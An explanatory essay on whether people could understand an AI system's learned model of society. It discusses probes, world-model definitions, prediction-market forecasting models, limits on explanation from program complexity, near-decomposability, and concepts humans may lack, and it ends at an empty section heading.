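# Whether humans can understand an AI's learned model of society, and what interpretability would require

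## What is a learned model of society?

A learned model of society is whatever inside a trained AI system lets it predict how people, groups and institutions will act. A system that forecasts elections or predicts whether a customer will accept an offer contains such a model, even if nobody set out to build it. The term covers small networks trained to bargain, as well as whatever a large language model (an AI system trained to predict text, like the ones behind ChatGPT) has learned about human behavior from books, news and conversation.

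People may come to rely on such predictions for decisions about taxes, policing or public health. An overseer, meaning a person or body that must approve, check or correct what an AI system does, would then want to know what a forecast is based on. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained AI systems. We don't yet know whether it could make a very capable model of society understandable, and the question is partly hypothetical because nobody has shown that any existing system has a superhuman model of society as a whole. Most of the evidence therefore comes from smaller or narrower models.

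### Written models and trained ones

Older models of society are easy to read. *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971) describes a computer model of the world with five main quantities, called levels: population, capital investment, natural resources, pollution, and the capital devoted to agriculture. Flows such as births and deaths raise and lower the levels, and a written rule sets each flow. The death rate depends on the size of the population, a normal lifetime, the food available per person, and pollution. It doubles if pollution reaches 20 times its 1970 severity and rises tenfold at 60 times.

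Forrester, an engineer at MIT, wrote these rules down as assumptions rather than deriving them statistically from past data, and he stressed that anyone could scrutinise each one. In one run he cut the use of natural resources by 75 per cent from 1970 and changed nothing else. The simulated population peaked in 2030 and fell to a sixth of that peak within 20 years, because growth continued until pollution stopped it. That forecast may be badly wrong, but a critic who thinks so can find the pollution rule, change a number in it and run the model again.

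Agent-based models are the other common type of designed model. They simulate many individual decision-makers who each follow written rules, and the group's behaviour emerges from their interactions. Writing the rules is laborious and requires knowing in advance what motivates people. In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) replaced these rules with calls to a neural network, in this case a language model. They invented ten residents of the United Arab Emirates, with occupations and attitudes to risk, and had the language model estimate how likely each was to go to work, take public transport and so on under different Covid restrictions. A fitted correction converted the averages into predicted changes in movement. The average error across six categories of place was 25.75, against 32.47 for a conventional statistical model, but the test covered only ten dates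 and the new system did much worse on grocery shopping and time at home.

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Training sets some of the numbers in this calculation, called *weights*. They start out random, and the training procedure repeatedly compares the network's guesses with the right answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers the network calculates for a particular input. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

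Dean Ball's essay *On AI "Black Boxes"* describes neural networks as grown rather than designed. It quotes the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, who says that machine learning searches for whatever works without having to make it understandable. The usual training procedure scores a model's predictions, but not whether a person could follow how the model reached them.

A trained network lacks several features of Forrester's model. Its weights have no labels like Forrester's "pollution", and a single unit may respond to several unrelated concepts. It contains no stated assumption about pollution and deaths for a critic to dispute. Forrester made agriculture a separate part of his model that affects population at marked points. Training doesn't impose such divisions, though it may produce some, which experiments can test. The network also has no author who can explain its reasoning. Its engineers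 can describe the data and the training procedure, but those do not by themselves explain why the finished network links a given policy to a given reaction.

Ball points out that researchers with access to a network can measure everything in it exactly. The difficulty is turning billions of numbers into statements that a person can use.

### What counts as a world model

Interpretability researchers look for *representations*, which are patterns of internal activity that reliably track something and take part in the computation. In a classic example from 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Although they had not trained it to measure sentiment, they found one neuron (a single unit of the network) whose activation tracked whether the reviewer was pleased or annoyed.

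The researchers established this with two tools. A *probe* is a simple predictor trained to read a chosen property from a model's activations, and here it could be as simple as reading one number. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to the activations, made to see what the changed part causes. It was needed here because the neuron might have tracked sentiment without affecting what the network wrote. When the researchers held the neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text.

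Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, who retell this case, turned the practice into a definition. Call the world W and the data that it gives rise to X. The first half of a network, f₁, turns data into activations Z, and the second half, f₂, turns activations into an output Y. A world model M is then a simplified picture of the world that one can reach by two routes. On one route somebody summarises the world directly, a step they write as φ₁. On the other, the world generates data (α), the network processes the data (f₁), and a simple probe (g) reads the activations. The network contains the world model if the two routes end in the same place:

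φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The small circle means applying the functions from right to left. In the review example, W is the reviewers and their moods, X is the text, φ₁ is a human labeller's judgement of the mood, and g picks out one neuron. The match only needs to be approximate, since it is seldom exact in real networks. Both φ₁ and g have to be simple, because a complex enough probe could do the computation itself and show little about the network.

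Li and colleagues add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. They call a world model *learned* only if an equally simple probe could not have read M directly from the input, and *emergent* only if the output does not already reveal M, as a sentiment classifier's output would. It is *causal* if M determines some aspect of the output, as the neuron determined the tone of the text. A *local* world model works only for some inputs, and they suspect that this is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system. Good performance is not enough, since they would not call a lookup table a model of tic-tac-toe even though it can predict the game perfectly.

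Showing that a language model has learned a world model is harder than it looks. Earlier researchers used probes to read the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures from the activations of Llama-2, a language model from Meta, and presented this as a sign of a world model. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran the same probes on static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. These vectors explained 50 to 59 per cent of the variation in coordinates and 42 to 57 per cent of the variation in death years, compared with 88 to 91 per cent for the published Llama-2 probes. Although Llama-2 did clearly better, much of what looked like an inner map was available from word associations, so a probe that finds social class or party loyalty inside a language model needs the same control.

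Under this definition, φ₁ is supposed to be simple, but nobody can write a society down as mathematics. For such cases, Li and colleagues suggest admitting only summaries that a person can reasonably understand. By that standard, a network that sorted people into categories no human uses would contain no world model, however well it predicted. The definition also covers only states of the world, not what happens when somebody acts.

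*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) includes that second element. It reserves the term "world model" for systems that maintain an internal state, model how it changes and generate testable predictions. It would cautiously allow the term for a model of a small team or a narrow institutional process. It argues against calling an unconstrained model of a whole nation a world model just because it is large or ambitious, since people react to predictions about themselves, institutions change, and groups disagree about what matters. "Learned model of society" is a looser term that covers whatever produces the predictions, including a collection of shortcuts that would fail both definitions.

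### By-product or purpose

Some learned models of society are by-products. A general language model can estimate how voters will react to a tax rise even though nobody trained it to, and no labelled part of the network holds the answer. *The Mouth is Not the Brain* (2026) runs its experiments on GPT-2, a small, old language model, partly because the leading systems may already contain implicit world models that nobody could separate from their other abilities.

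Other models of society are trained specifically for the purpose. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, trained a fairly small network to predict how the other parties in a negotiation or mediation will respond to a proposed move. The network returns a short list of possible replies with their probabilities and consequences. In their illustration, a seller can ask $90 with a 60 per cent chance of acceptance or $80 with a 90 per cent chance. The expected revenue is $54 at the higher price and $72 at the lower, so the seller asks $80. Anyone can check that arithmetic, but the output doesn't show why the chance of acceptance at $90 should be 60 per cent. A survey, *World Models* (2026), lists easy inspection among the advantages of models that predict in ordinary language. That seems right for the predicted states, but the computation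 that produced them is still hidden in the network's weights.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit attempt at a larger scale in *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*. Their Social World Model predicts how collective beliefs change when news arrives. They measure belief by prices on prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts on questions such as whether a central bank will raise rates. A price of 0.69 represents a 69 per cent chance of "yes".

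The *state* is the text of one question and its recent daily prices (16 days in the main experiments). An *event* is a news item. The *transition*, P(next state | state, event), is the probability of tomorrow's state given today's state and one event. Since the wording of the question does not change, the system only has to predict the next price. A *null event* covers days when no news item explains the price change. Yu and colleagues wrote the rule for this case by hand, setting tomorrow's expected price equal to today's price.

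Two language models with 8 billion weights each share the work. One, the attributor, spreads probability over the candidate news items and the null event. The other estimates how far the price would move if a given item were the cause. The forecast adds these up:

forecast = today's price + the sum, over all news items, of (probability that this item is the driver) × (predicted move if it is)

For a contract on a meeting between Trump and Putin, the attributor assigned a probability of 0.583 to a report about a peace deal, and the second model predicted that the report would raise the forecast by 0.12. The report therefore added about 0.07 to the forecast, the product of the two numbers.

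No dataset records which news moved which price, so Yu and colleagues made their own labels. They used a much larger language model to pick the most likely cause of each move after the fact, then trained the two smaller models on those picks without showing them the outcome in advance. The benchmark, SWM-Bench, contains about 12,800 daily transitions from more than 3,200 markets on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, filtered to favour volatile days. The test period begins in November 2025.

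The headline results cover only test days for which the larger model had found a news cause. On those days, the system predicted the direction of the move correctly 84.5 per cent of the time on Kalshi, against 71.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the same news. Such days can be identified only in hindsight and are a minority, with an attribution rate of 19 per cent on Kalshi and 10 per cent on Polymarket. Over the full Kalshi test set, the lead shrinks to 58.9 against 56.4 per cent. On Polymarket, several forecasters that saw only past prices did better than the system, the best of them reaching 59.2 per cent against 53.5. The system also did not beat a naive forecast on the size of the moves over the full sets, if its scaled errors of 1.01 and 1.14 follow the usual convention in which 1 is the naive score. These results are respectable for a small model predicting next-day prices, but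 the system is still far from a model of society.

Yu and colleagues rely on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that a single event causes each move. Events often act jointly, and Yu and colleagues admit that the estimated effect of one event may then be too large. The second is that, given the current state, the market did not itself cause the events. That is plausible for a scheduled announcement but weak where traders react to one another. Traders seem to do so on Polymarket, since 42 per cent of its large moves later reversed, compared with 17 per cent on Kalshi. Where the second assumption fails, the system still predicts, but its estimates no longer measure what an event causes.

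A person can read part of this system. The attributor's list shows which news item counts most toward a given forecast, and the choice often makes sense. For example, when a contract on a Japanese rate rise jumped from 0.69 to 0.84, the larger labelling model attributed the jump to an earlier report that the central bank was considering an increase. But it also attributed a sharp fall in an Ethereum contract to an article about Ethereum trading flat, and it used the same article to explain other Ethereum contracts whether they had risen or fallen. The results also depend heavily on the labelling model. One with 397 billion weights found a news cause for 11.9 per cent of transitions, while one with 32 billion found a cause for 47.8 per cent. The list may therefore reflect sensible guesses about causes, or it may only match articles to contracts by topic.

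The transition happens inside a language model, which outputs only a single number. When Yu and colleagues gave the system a hypothetical report of record corporate profits on a weak yen, it lowered the odds of a Japanese rate rise by 0.13. They argue that the odds should have gone up, because a weak currency makes imports more expensive and pushes the central bank to act. They attribute the error to a shallow rule of thumb that strong profits favour leaving policy alone. They may well be right, but the only evidence in this case is the number, and other reasoning could have led to the same mistake.

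### Four degrees of understanding

Understanding such a model can mean several things. A person might be able to predict its outputs, know which factors it uses, or follow how it combines them. Or she might understand the model as a whole, seeing why its parts fit together as they do and what would change if one of them were different.

*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) uses an example from Douglas Hofstadter that distinguishes these degrees. A huge arrangement of dominoes works as a computer that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, the dominoes that would signal a divisor never fall. Someone who has tracked every domino can explain that the neighbouring dominoes did not fall either, and so on back to the start. This account is correct but misses the reason, which is that 641 is prime. Someone else, who knows what the machine is for and can do arithmetic,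 can predict the result without following a single domino. The paper uses the example to question whether tracking states would amount to understanding in an AI model, but the example applies equally to people trying to understand one. It also suggests that the four degrees do not form a ladder, since a person can have the first without the third, or the third without the fourth.

Readers of Forrester's model can see its factors and how they combine. Predicting what the model will do still takes a computer, and Forrester says such models usually surprise the people whose assumptions went into them. In the Social World Model, the factors are partly visible through the attributor, and so is the final sum. But readers can't see how the model turns a piece of news into a predicted move, and any knowledge of society it has would have to be in that step.

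### The argument for concern

The worry about learned models of society can be put as an argument:

1. An AI system that predicts society well across many situations needs a rich model of it.
2. Training yields such a model without regard to whether people can read it.
3. Human comprehension has limits.
4. Oversight of the system requires comprehension of its model.
5. So oversight may fail.

All four premises can be tested against evidence. The first becomes doubtful if a short list of readable factors predicts nearly as well as the large model. The second describes ordinary training accurately, but training that doesn't select for readability can still produce something readable, such as the sentiment neuron. The argument needs the stronger claim that most of a capable model comes out unreadable, and that its builders could not train a readable one without losing much of the accuracy. Experiments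 can test both parts of this claim.

Nobody disputes the third premise as it stands, but people disagree about whether a model of society would exceed the limits. It could do so in two ways, which call for different remedies. The model might have too many interacting parts for anyone to hold in mind, even if each part were familiar. Or it might rest on concepts that humans lack, in which case people could not understand even a model with few parts unless they could learn those concepts. The fourth premise is the least secure, because it does not specify a degree of understanding. An overseer who only has to catch bad forecasts may just need to predict the model's outputs and know the main factors, while one who has to judge an untried policy may need to follow how the model combines those factors.

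## Could it be too complex for anyone to grasp?

People built models of society that they could not fully understand long before anyone trained a neural network to predict it. In the early 1960s Charles Bonini, a doctoral student at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, wrote a computer simulation of a firm that decided how much to produce and what prices to charge. He could simulate many years of decisions in a short time and change the firm or its surroundings. Yet he admitted in his dissertation that he could not fully explain why the firm behaved as it did, because his model was too complex for him to trace causes through it.

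A fellow student later named the problem Bonini's paradox. Starbuck (2004) explains in *Why I Stopped Trying to Understand the Real World* that, in general, the more realistic a model becomes, the closer it comes to being as hard to understand as the thing it represents. Having the program record its own steps doesn't remove the difficulty, he points out, because the record contains so many tiny steps that reading it becomes a research problem too. He also cites studies showing that to understand a program, people need to reason both forward, from an assumption to its consequences, and backward, from a result to the assumptions responsible for it. Running a simulation does the forward reasoning, but Bonini was stuck on the backward reasoning, which an overseer also needs when a forecast looks wrong.

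### Small systems mislead people too

Forrester argued in 1971 that people go wrong even with small models, because the human mind did not evolve to follow feedback, in which the effect of an action in turn changes its cause. He would build a computer model of one person's beliefs about a system and refine it until that person agreed with every assumption. The simulated system then usually behaved differently from what the person had expected. People tended to understand the parts correctly but mispredict how they would behave together. Forrester was reporting from his own practice and gave no count of how often this happened. In his 1995 revision of the paper, he still held that people mostly have enough information but fail to see what it implies.

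In one example from his model, a city builds cheap housing to help its poorest residents. The housing attracts more people than the local economy can employ and takes up land that could have held workplaces, so living standards fall until people stop arriving. Someone who studied only housing would miss this, because the harm comes through migration and jobs. The result follows from the model's assumptions and may not hold for real cities.

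Experiments support the general claim about human judgement. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, studied how people reason about quantities that build up over time, such as a national debt. In a task that they and others have used, students look at a graph of people entering and leaving a shop. More than 90 per cent correctly answer questions about the flows, such as when most people entered, but fewer than half can work out when the shop was fullest. The shop keeps filling as long as more people enter than leave, even while the number entering falls. Cronin and colleagues found that trouble reading graphs, unfamiliarity with the setting and lack of motivation did not explain the failure. The task contains only one running total and no feedback. However, it tests unaided judgement, and anyone who kept a tally on paper would get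 the answer.

Writing a model by hand therefore doesn't guarantee that its author will understand what it does, and a model that is understood can still be wrong. *Magical systems thinking*, a critical essay in Works in Progress, says that world GDP is now about five times its 1970 level, that the death rate from air pollution almost halved between 1990 and 2021, and that neither should have been possible under Forrester's world model.

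Learning adds difficulties that Bonini and Forrester did not face. A trained network's weights have no labels, so people have to work out what its parts are before they can study how the parts combine. Forrester's world model has dozens of relationships, while each network in the Social World Model has 8 billion weights. A modeller who writes rules by hand eventually runs out of ideas or patience, which keeps the number of rules small enough for people to follow. Training has no such limit and can add any number of small adjustments that reduce the error.

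### When a short description is possible

The size of a model does not by itself determine whether people can grasp it, because something very large can have a short description. A string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 takes one sentence to describe, whereas a record of a million coin flips has no description much shorter than the record itself. A short description can capture something large only if that thing has regularities that make it compressible.

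Suppose a model uses 20 yes-or-no facts about a person to predict whether she will vote. The facts can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or 1,048,576, so a full table of the predictions needs one bit (a single yes or no) for each combination. If the model predicts a vote whenever at least 11 of the facts are true, that one rule can replace the table. If the predictions follow no pattern, no description will be much shorter than the table. Nearly all possible tables are patternless, because there are far fewer short descriptions than tables. Fewer than one table in 2⁹⁹ has a description at least 100 bits shorter than the table itself.

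A model that predicts new cases well must have picked up regularities, since nobody can predict coin flips from earlier ones. Stating those regularities might still take a very long time. At 16 bits each, 8 billion weights fill 16 gigabytes, roughly as much as the text of 27,000 long books. This is an upper limit, and the shortest description could be far shorter, but no general procedure exists for finding it.

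### What the theorem on explanation proves

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this idea to prove a theorem about explanations. He treats an AI system as a function f that assigns an output to every input. An explanation is a simpler function g that imitates f. Such an imitation is a *surrogate*, meaning a simpler model that people study in place of a complicated one. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes a function. He counts a function as interpretable if its K falls below some threshold that stands for human capacity. The theorem is:

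if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

The constant c depends on the programming language, not on the model. To prove the result, suppose g agreed with f on every input. They would then be the same function, so the short program for g would also compute f. This is impossible, because that program is shorter than K(f), which is by definition the length of the shortest program for f.

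An explanation that is both exact and much simpler than the model is therefore impossible. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, so it is secure, but it does not establish how many inputs a simpler explanation gets wrong, or how badly. Suppose the voting model follows the 11-of-20 rule except in 1,000 combinations that have no pattern. An exact description has to list these exceptions, which takes more than 10,000 bits. The rule alone is wrong for about 0.1 per cent of the combinations. It may still be a very good explanation, unless the exceptions describe the voters who decide an election.

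The outlook is much worse for a function with no pattern at all. Rao shows that if f answers yes or no at random, then almost certainly every much shorter explanation is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. (He claims this for explanations nearly as long as the full table, but his proof supports it only up to about 18 per cent of that length.)

For the cases in between, Rao defines a degree of compressibility, α. An explanation with error δ needs at most δ^−α bits, up to a constant factor. Halving the error doubles this limit if α is 1 and multiplies it by 1,024 if α is 10. Whether people can approximately understand a model of society depends on how fast the error falls as the explanation gets longer, and nobody appears to have measured this for a large model.

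Approximate explanations can be shorter if real inputs vary in fewer ways than the input format allows. Rao gives the example of data with 1,000 measurements per case that lie close to a 10-dimensional surface. The limit on the explanation's length then grows with an exponent of 10 instead of 1,000. Data about people probably have some of this structure, since income, schooling and address tend to go together. But even ten dimensions, divided into ten steps each, give ten billion cells, each with its own value.

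An explanation can also be shorter if it covers only a small region, such as loan applicants who resemble one particular person. If the output barely changes within the region, a single number is enough. Rao claims that the length grows only slowly as the region gets larger, but his proof leaves out the space needed to store a different value for each part of the region.

Rao then argues that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can follow, and negligible error at the same time. That conclusion requires the error to become large as models outgrow human capacity, which his theorems do not establish. They show only that the worst error is at least as large as the smallest possible difference between two outputs. For a model that reports probabilities in whole percentage points, that difference is one point, however complex the model is.

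Program length is also a doubtful measure of how hard something is to understand. A telephone directory is long but easy to use. Some very short programs behave in ways that nobody can predict without running every step, a property Wolfram calls computational irreducibility.

Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, argues on philosophical grounds that complete transparency is a vain hope, and expects only partial interpretations. He retells a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which mapmakers draw a map of an empire as large as the empire itself, and later generations find it useless. The story makes the loss of completeness look less serious, since a map's usefulness depends on leaving things out.

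The greater danger is that people will accept a partial explanation that is wrong. Starbuck recalls spending a couple of weeks in 1966 working out a complete and logical explanation for puzzling correlations from an experiment. He then discovered that the correlations were wrong because his assistant had left out two minus signs. An approximate explanation of a learned model therefore needs a measured error rate on the cases that matter, however convincing it sounds.

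### Taking a complex system apart

A complex system is easier to understand if people can study it one part at a time. Herbert Simon argued in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity* that they often can, because many complex systems have parts whose components interact strongly with each other and only weakly with those of other parts. He called this *near-decomposability*. In one of his examples, heat spreads quickly within each room of a building and slowly through the walls between rooms. Someone studying one room can ignore the others over a few minutes, and over a day needs to know only their average temperatures.

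A small calculation shows how this works and where it stops working. Suppose two towns, North and South, each have two variables, shop sales and jobs, measured as distances from their normal levels. Every month, a variable's new value is 0.5 times its old value, plus 0.4 times the other variable in the same town, plus 0.01 times each variable in the other town. At the start, North's sales are 20 points above normal and everything else is normal.

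After one month, North's sales are at 10 and its jobs at 8, while South's sales and jobs are both at 0.2. After two months, North's sales and jobs are at 8.2 and 8.0, so the town's average already describes it well. If we treat the towns separately by dropping the 0.01 links, North's average falls by a tenth each month and South's doesn't change. The table compares the averages without links to those with links of 0.01 and 0.06.

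| Links between towns | Month | North, actual | North, treated alone | South, actual | South, treated alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 5.93 | 5.90 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 5 | 6.96 | 5.90 | 4.08 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 20 | 7.46 | 1.22 | 7.39 | 0 |

With links of 0.01, treating North alone gives an error of half a per cent after five months and about 9 per cent after 20. It also misses the small disturbance in South. Tracking the two town averages and the link between them removes both errors, so the two averages can replace the four numbers.

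With links of 0.06, each town keeps pushing the other further above normal, though either alone would return to normal. By month 20 both are more than 7 points above normal and growing by about 2 per cent a month, even though these links are still much weaker than those inside each town. The links between parts therefore have to be weak enough for a shock to fade faster than the parts pass it back and forth, not just weaker than the links within each part.

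### Does society come apart this way?

Some of society can be understood by studying small parts of it. When a factory closes, nearby shops suffer within months, while distant towns may be hardly affected. In *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) simulated agents who dealt only with fixed neighbours. A stable minority cooperated whether the population was 10 or 100,000, so a researcher could have learned about the whole population from a few neighbourhoods. When agents met random partners instead, cooperation collapsed at a population between 20 and 40, because the same two agents rarely met again. The agents followed simple written rules, so the result shows how patterns of contact can affect cooperation but is only indirect evidence about people.

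A financial panic breaks the separation between banks. In calm times, a bank's health depends mostly on its own loans and depositors. But when one bank urgently needs cash, it sells assets and their price falls. Other banks that hold the same assets then look weaker and may have to sell too, and depositors who see the trouble withdraw their money. The shared assets mattered little until one bank had to sell in a hurry, so someone who measured the links between banks during calm years would have found something like 0.01, which would be far too low once the panic began.

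A system that can't be separated into independent parts can still have a simple description. In the example with links of 0.06, the two towns end up so close together that one number nearly describes both. Wu and Xiao found something similar when agents made judgements in sequence and influenced those who came after: the crowd contained only about four independent signals, however large it grew. A herd may be easier to summarise than a crowd of people who think for themselves. Knowing when society will switch from one pattern to the other is harder, and a model would need to capture that switch to predict panics well.

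Wu and Xiao also tested whether they could explain a whole group's behaviour by adding up separate influences. For each route by which information reaches agents, they multiplied how often it reaches a decision by how much it changes that decision:

total effect = the sum, over all routes, of (reach × response) + interactions

In a group of eight language-model agents that passed on reports about one another's behaviour, the separate routes accounted for the total effect exactly, leaving nothing to attribute to interactions. The same was true in a group of 64, but that is weak evidence because the reports reached none of the group's 945 decisions, so there was no effect to explain.

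Even where society divides neatly into parts, a network trained on it may not, because training doesn't require it to. Simon warned that complex systems without such divisions might largely escape human understanding.

### Three different claims

People who call a model too complex to understand may mean that nobody understands it yet, that no single person could hold all of it in mind, or that nobody could understand any part of it. These claims need different evidence, but people often treat an argument for one as an argument for another.

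If nobody understands a model yet, that reflects the work people have done so far. Nobody understood Bonini's simulation when he finished his dissertation, but better tools or more time might have changed that.

Almost certainly, no single person could hold all of a rich learned model of society in mind. But the same is true of biology, and even of some single results in mathematics. The proof classifying the finite simple groups, which are basic building blocks in the study of symmetry, fills more than 10,000 pages written by about 100 mathematicians. People can still use such knowledge because a specialist can check one part and pass on the result without everything behind it. A heart surgeon relies on chemistry she could not work out herself. This division of labour depends on near-decomposability, which means that the parts are separate enough to study and their results are short enough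 to pass on.

The comparison with science is too optimistic in two respects. Scientists write for other scientists, so they choose terms and build theories that they can teach. A trained network comes with no such terms or theories, so people would have to develop them all themselves. Building a science also takes decades, and AI developers replace their models much sooner.

The claim that nobody could understand any part of a model is the most serious for oversight, but complexity supports it least. Rao's theorem concerns exact explanations of a whole function, and an explanation of one small region can be short. Trained networks can also contain readable parts, such as the sentiment neuron. A model could still be hard to study piece by piece if its parts depended heavily on one another, or if each part tracked something for which people have no concept.

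## Could it use concepts that humans lack?

Government statisticians divide adults into those who have a job, those who are looking for one, and everyone else. A network trained to predict spending might divide them differently. If it split the unemployed into seven groups with different spending habits, people could still describe each group in the statisticians' terms, because everyone in it is unemployed. But if the network put 300 people with jobs and 200 without into one group and treated them all alike, knowing that a woman belonged to that group wouldn't tell us whether she had a job, and the statisticians might have no word for what the 500 people had in common.

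*Ontology mismatch* occurs when a model divides the world into different things and properties than humans do. It can arise even in a model with few parts, and when it does, it is hard to say what an honest report from the model should contain.

### Finding a pattern without knowing what it means

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) argues that large language models may contain *xeno-representations*, which it defines as representations that a model uses and for which no adequate human concept exists. A model could have superhuman skill without them. A scientific idea that nobody would have thought of doesn't require one either, if people can understand it once they hear it. Unfamiliar combinations of familiar concepts also don't count, since anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand what a mermaid is.

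Pierucci and colleagues set this out with three sets. M contains every distinction that a particular model represents and uses. H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. X is the rest:

X = M \ H

The backslash means "without". Human concepts that the model doesn't represent fall outside all three sets. X can be empty under these definitions.

Whether a representation counts as a xeno-representation depends on the meaning of "adequate", which has no stated threshold, and on when the question is asked. A network that tracked the variance of incomes would have had a xeno-representation in 1600, before anyone had worked out the concept of variance, but it wouldn't have one today. Membership in X can therefore be temporary. Whether people could learn a model's concepts is a further question for experiments.

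Researchers can locate a representation without being able to interpret it. They may know which pattern of activity they are studying, when it occurs and what happens if they change it, but not what it stands for. Pierucci and colleagues compare this with sperm whale research, where biologists have described the rhythms and combinations of the calls but much of their function remains unknown.

They require a candidate xeno-representation to have three properties. Researchers must be able to find it repeatedly across a defined range of contexts. Changing it must affect the model's computation or behaviour. And attempts to interpret it must give weak or unstable answers even though the representation itself is stable.

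Suppose a model that forecasts conflict contains a pattern that becomes active before a political party splits, before a firm's founders fall out and before a band breaks up. Researchers would first check that the pattern also appears before splits in new cases. They would then suppress it and see whether the forecasts got worse than they did after a random change of the same size, since any damage to the model might make them worse. Finally, they would ask analysts to describe the pattern. If one called it resentment and another called it rivalry over credit, and they couldn't use either description to predict when it would appear next, the pattern would qualify as a concept that humans lack.

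A better analyst might still notice a week later that it tracks two people with equal claims to the final decision. The third property means only that people have so far failed to interpret something, which is poor evidence that nobody could. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate may later turn out to have an ordinary meaning.

Their paper proposes a research programme and reports no confirmed xeno-representation. The specimens it lists are hypothetical, and some barely fit the definition. For example, activating the "echoid" would make distant words more likely to share a spelling feature. That would be an odd thing for a model to track, but they acknowledge that people could describe it completely.

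### Counting the possible distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that there are more possible distinctions than human language can describe. Each property, such as representing Paris, corresponds to a subset of the internal states that a network could be in during its calculation. If there are infinitely many such states, Cantor's theorem shows that the subsets can't all be put in a numbered list. Finite descriptions can all be put in such a list, because there are only finitely many of each length, so some properties have no finite description.

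Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has a finite number of states. N states have 2ᴺ subsets, and most of these have no short description, for the same reason that most tables of voting predictions have none. For example, 20 states have 1,048,576 subsets, but there are only 1,024 ten-bit codes, enough for about one subset in a thousand. Twenty-bit codes would be enough for every subset, but the length required grows with the number of states. Ten activations stored at 16 bits each have 2¹⁶⁰ joint states, so specifying an arbitrary subset of them would take 2¹⁶⁰ bits, far more than all the storage in the world.

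The argument is about possible distinctions and doesn't show which ones a trained model uses. A thermostat that can register 1,000 temperatures has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets of readings, but it uses only the one containing the temperatures at which the heating should come on. The number of possible subsets doesn't show that the thermostat has concepts beyond human reach. Pierucci and colleagues agree that most subsets are arbitrary and that only experiments can show which ones a model uses.

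The infinite version of the argument is even less relevant to trained networks. A network is a file of weights and a program that runs them, which together are a finite description. Any distinction it computes can be described as "the states for which this program, with these weights, gives a number above 0.5". Pierucci and colleagues count computer code as a form of description, so a trained network can't compute any of the properties that have no description. The remaining question is whether people could find a description that is short enough to use and tells them what the states have in common. Counting subsets doesn't answer that question, and it doesn't show whether the obstacle is a lack of concepts or only the length of the description.

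### Why an AI might share our concepts

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment theory, defends the opposing view, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so very different minds will tend to arrive at the same ones. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. That would be impossible if all the countless ways of dividing up a scene were equally likely meanings, so babies must narrow down the candidates before they hear the word.

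Wentworth and Lorell also take seriously an objection made famous by the philosopher W. V. Quine, that two models can make exactly the same predictions with entirely different internal structures. They therefore ask when one agent can be sure that her concepts are recoverable from another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between them with a *latent*, meaning a variable that nobody observes directly. Alice's latent, Λ, is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

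mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once Λ is known, learning X₁ doesn't help predict X₂. Redundancy means that either set of observations alone is enough to work out Λ. Temperature meets both conditions for two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium, because a thermometer in either part gives the same reading and nothing else connects their detailed states.

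Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, then Bob's latent determines it, provided that his also satisfies mediation. Mediation requires Bob's latent to capture everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. That includes Alice's latent, since it can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. They also prove that no other kind of latent is guaranteed to be determined by Bob's in this way, and that the result holds despite small errors in the conditions.

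Some social quantities come close to meeting these conditions. One example is a party's true share of support, Λ, when two separate polls each sample 1,000 voters from the same electorate. Given the true share, the first poll doesn't help to predict the second. Either poll gives the share to within about three percentage points, and larger polls would be more precise. An AI that makes the same predictions about such polls, and whose internal variables account for the link between them, must contain something that nearly determines the party's support. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for one voter's reason for changing sides, because other voters' answers don't reveal it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist.

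The theorem gives only limited reassurance about a superhuman model. If a human concept is natural, the theorem guarantees that the AI's variables determine it, but the AI may also have any number of other variables. In Pierucci and colleagues' terms, the theorem can show that something belongs in H, but not that X is empty. It also doesn't guarantee that the translation between the AI's variables and the human concept will be short.

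The assumption of equal predictions matters most here. A superhuman model of society would by definition predict some things better than people do, and the theorem covers only observations on which their predictions agree. For those observations, the theorem also works in reverse, so human variables determine any natural latent in the AI's model. Unfamiliar concepts are therefore most likely where the AI's variables aren't natural, or where it predicts better than people, which would also be the reason for using such a model.

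### Do different models converge?

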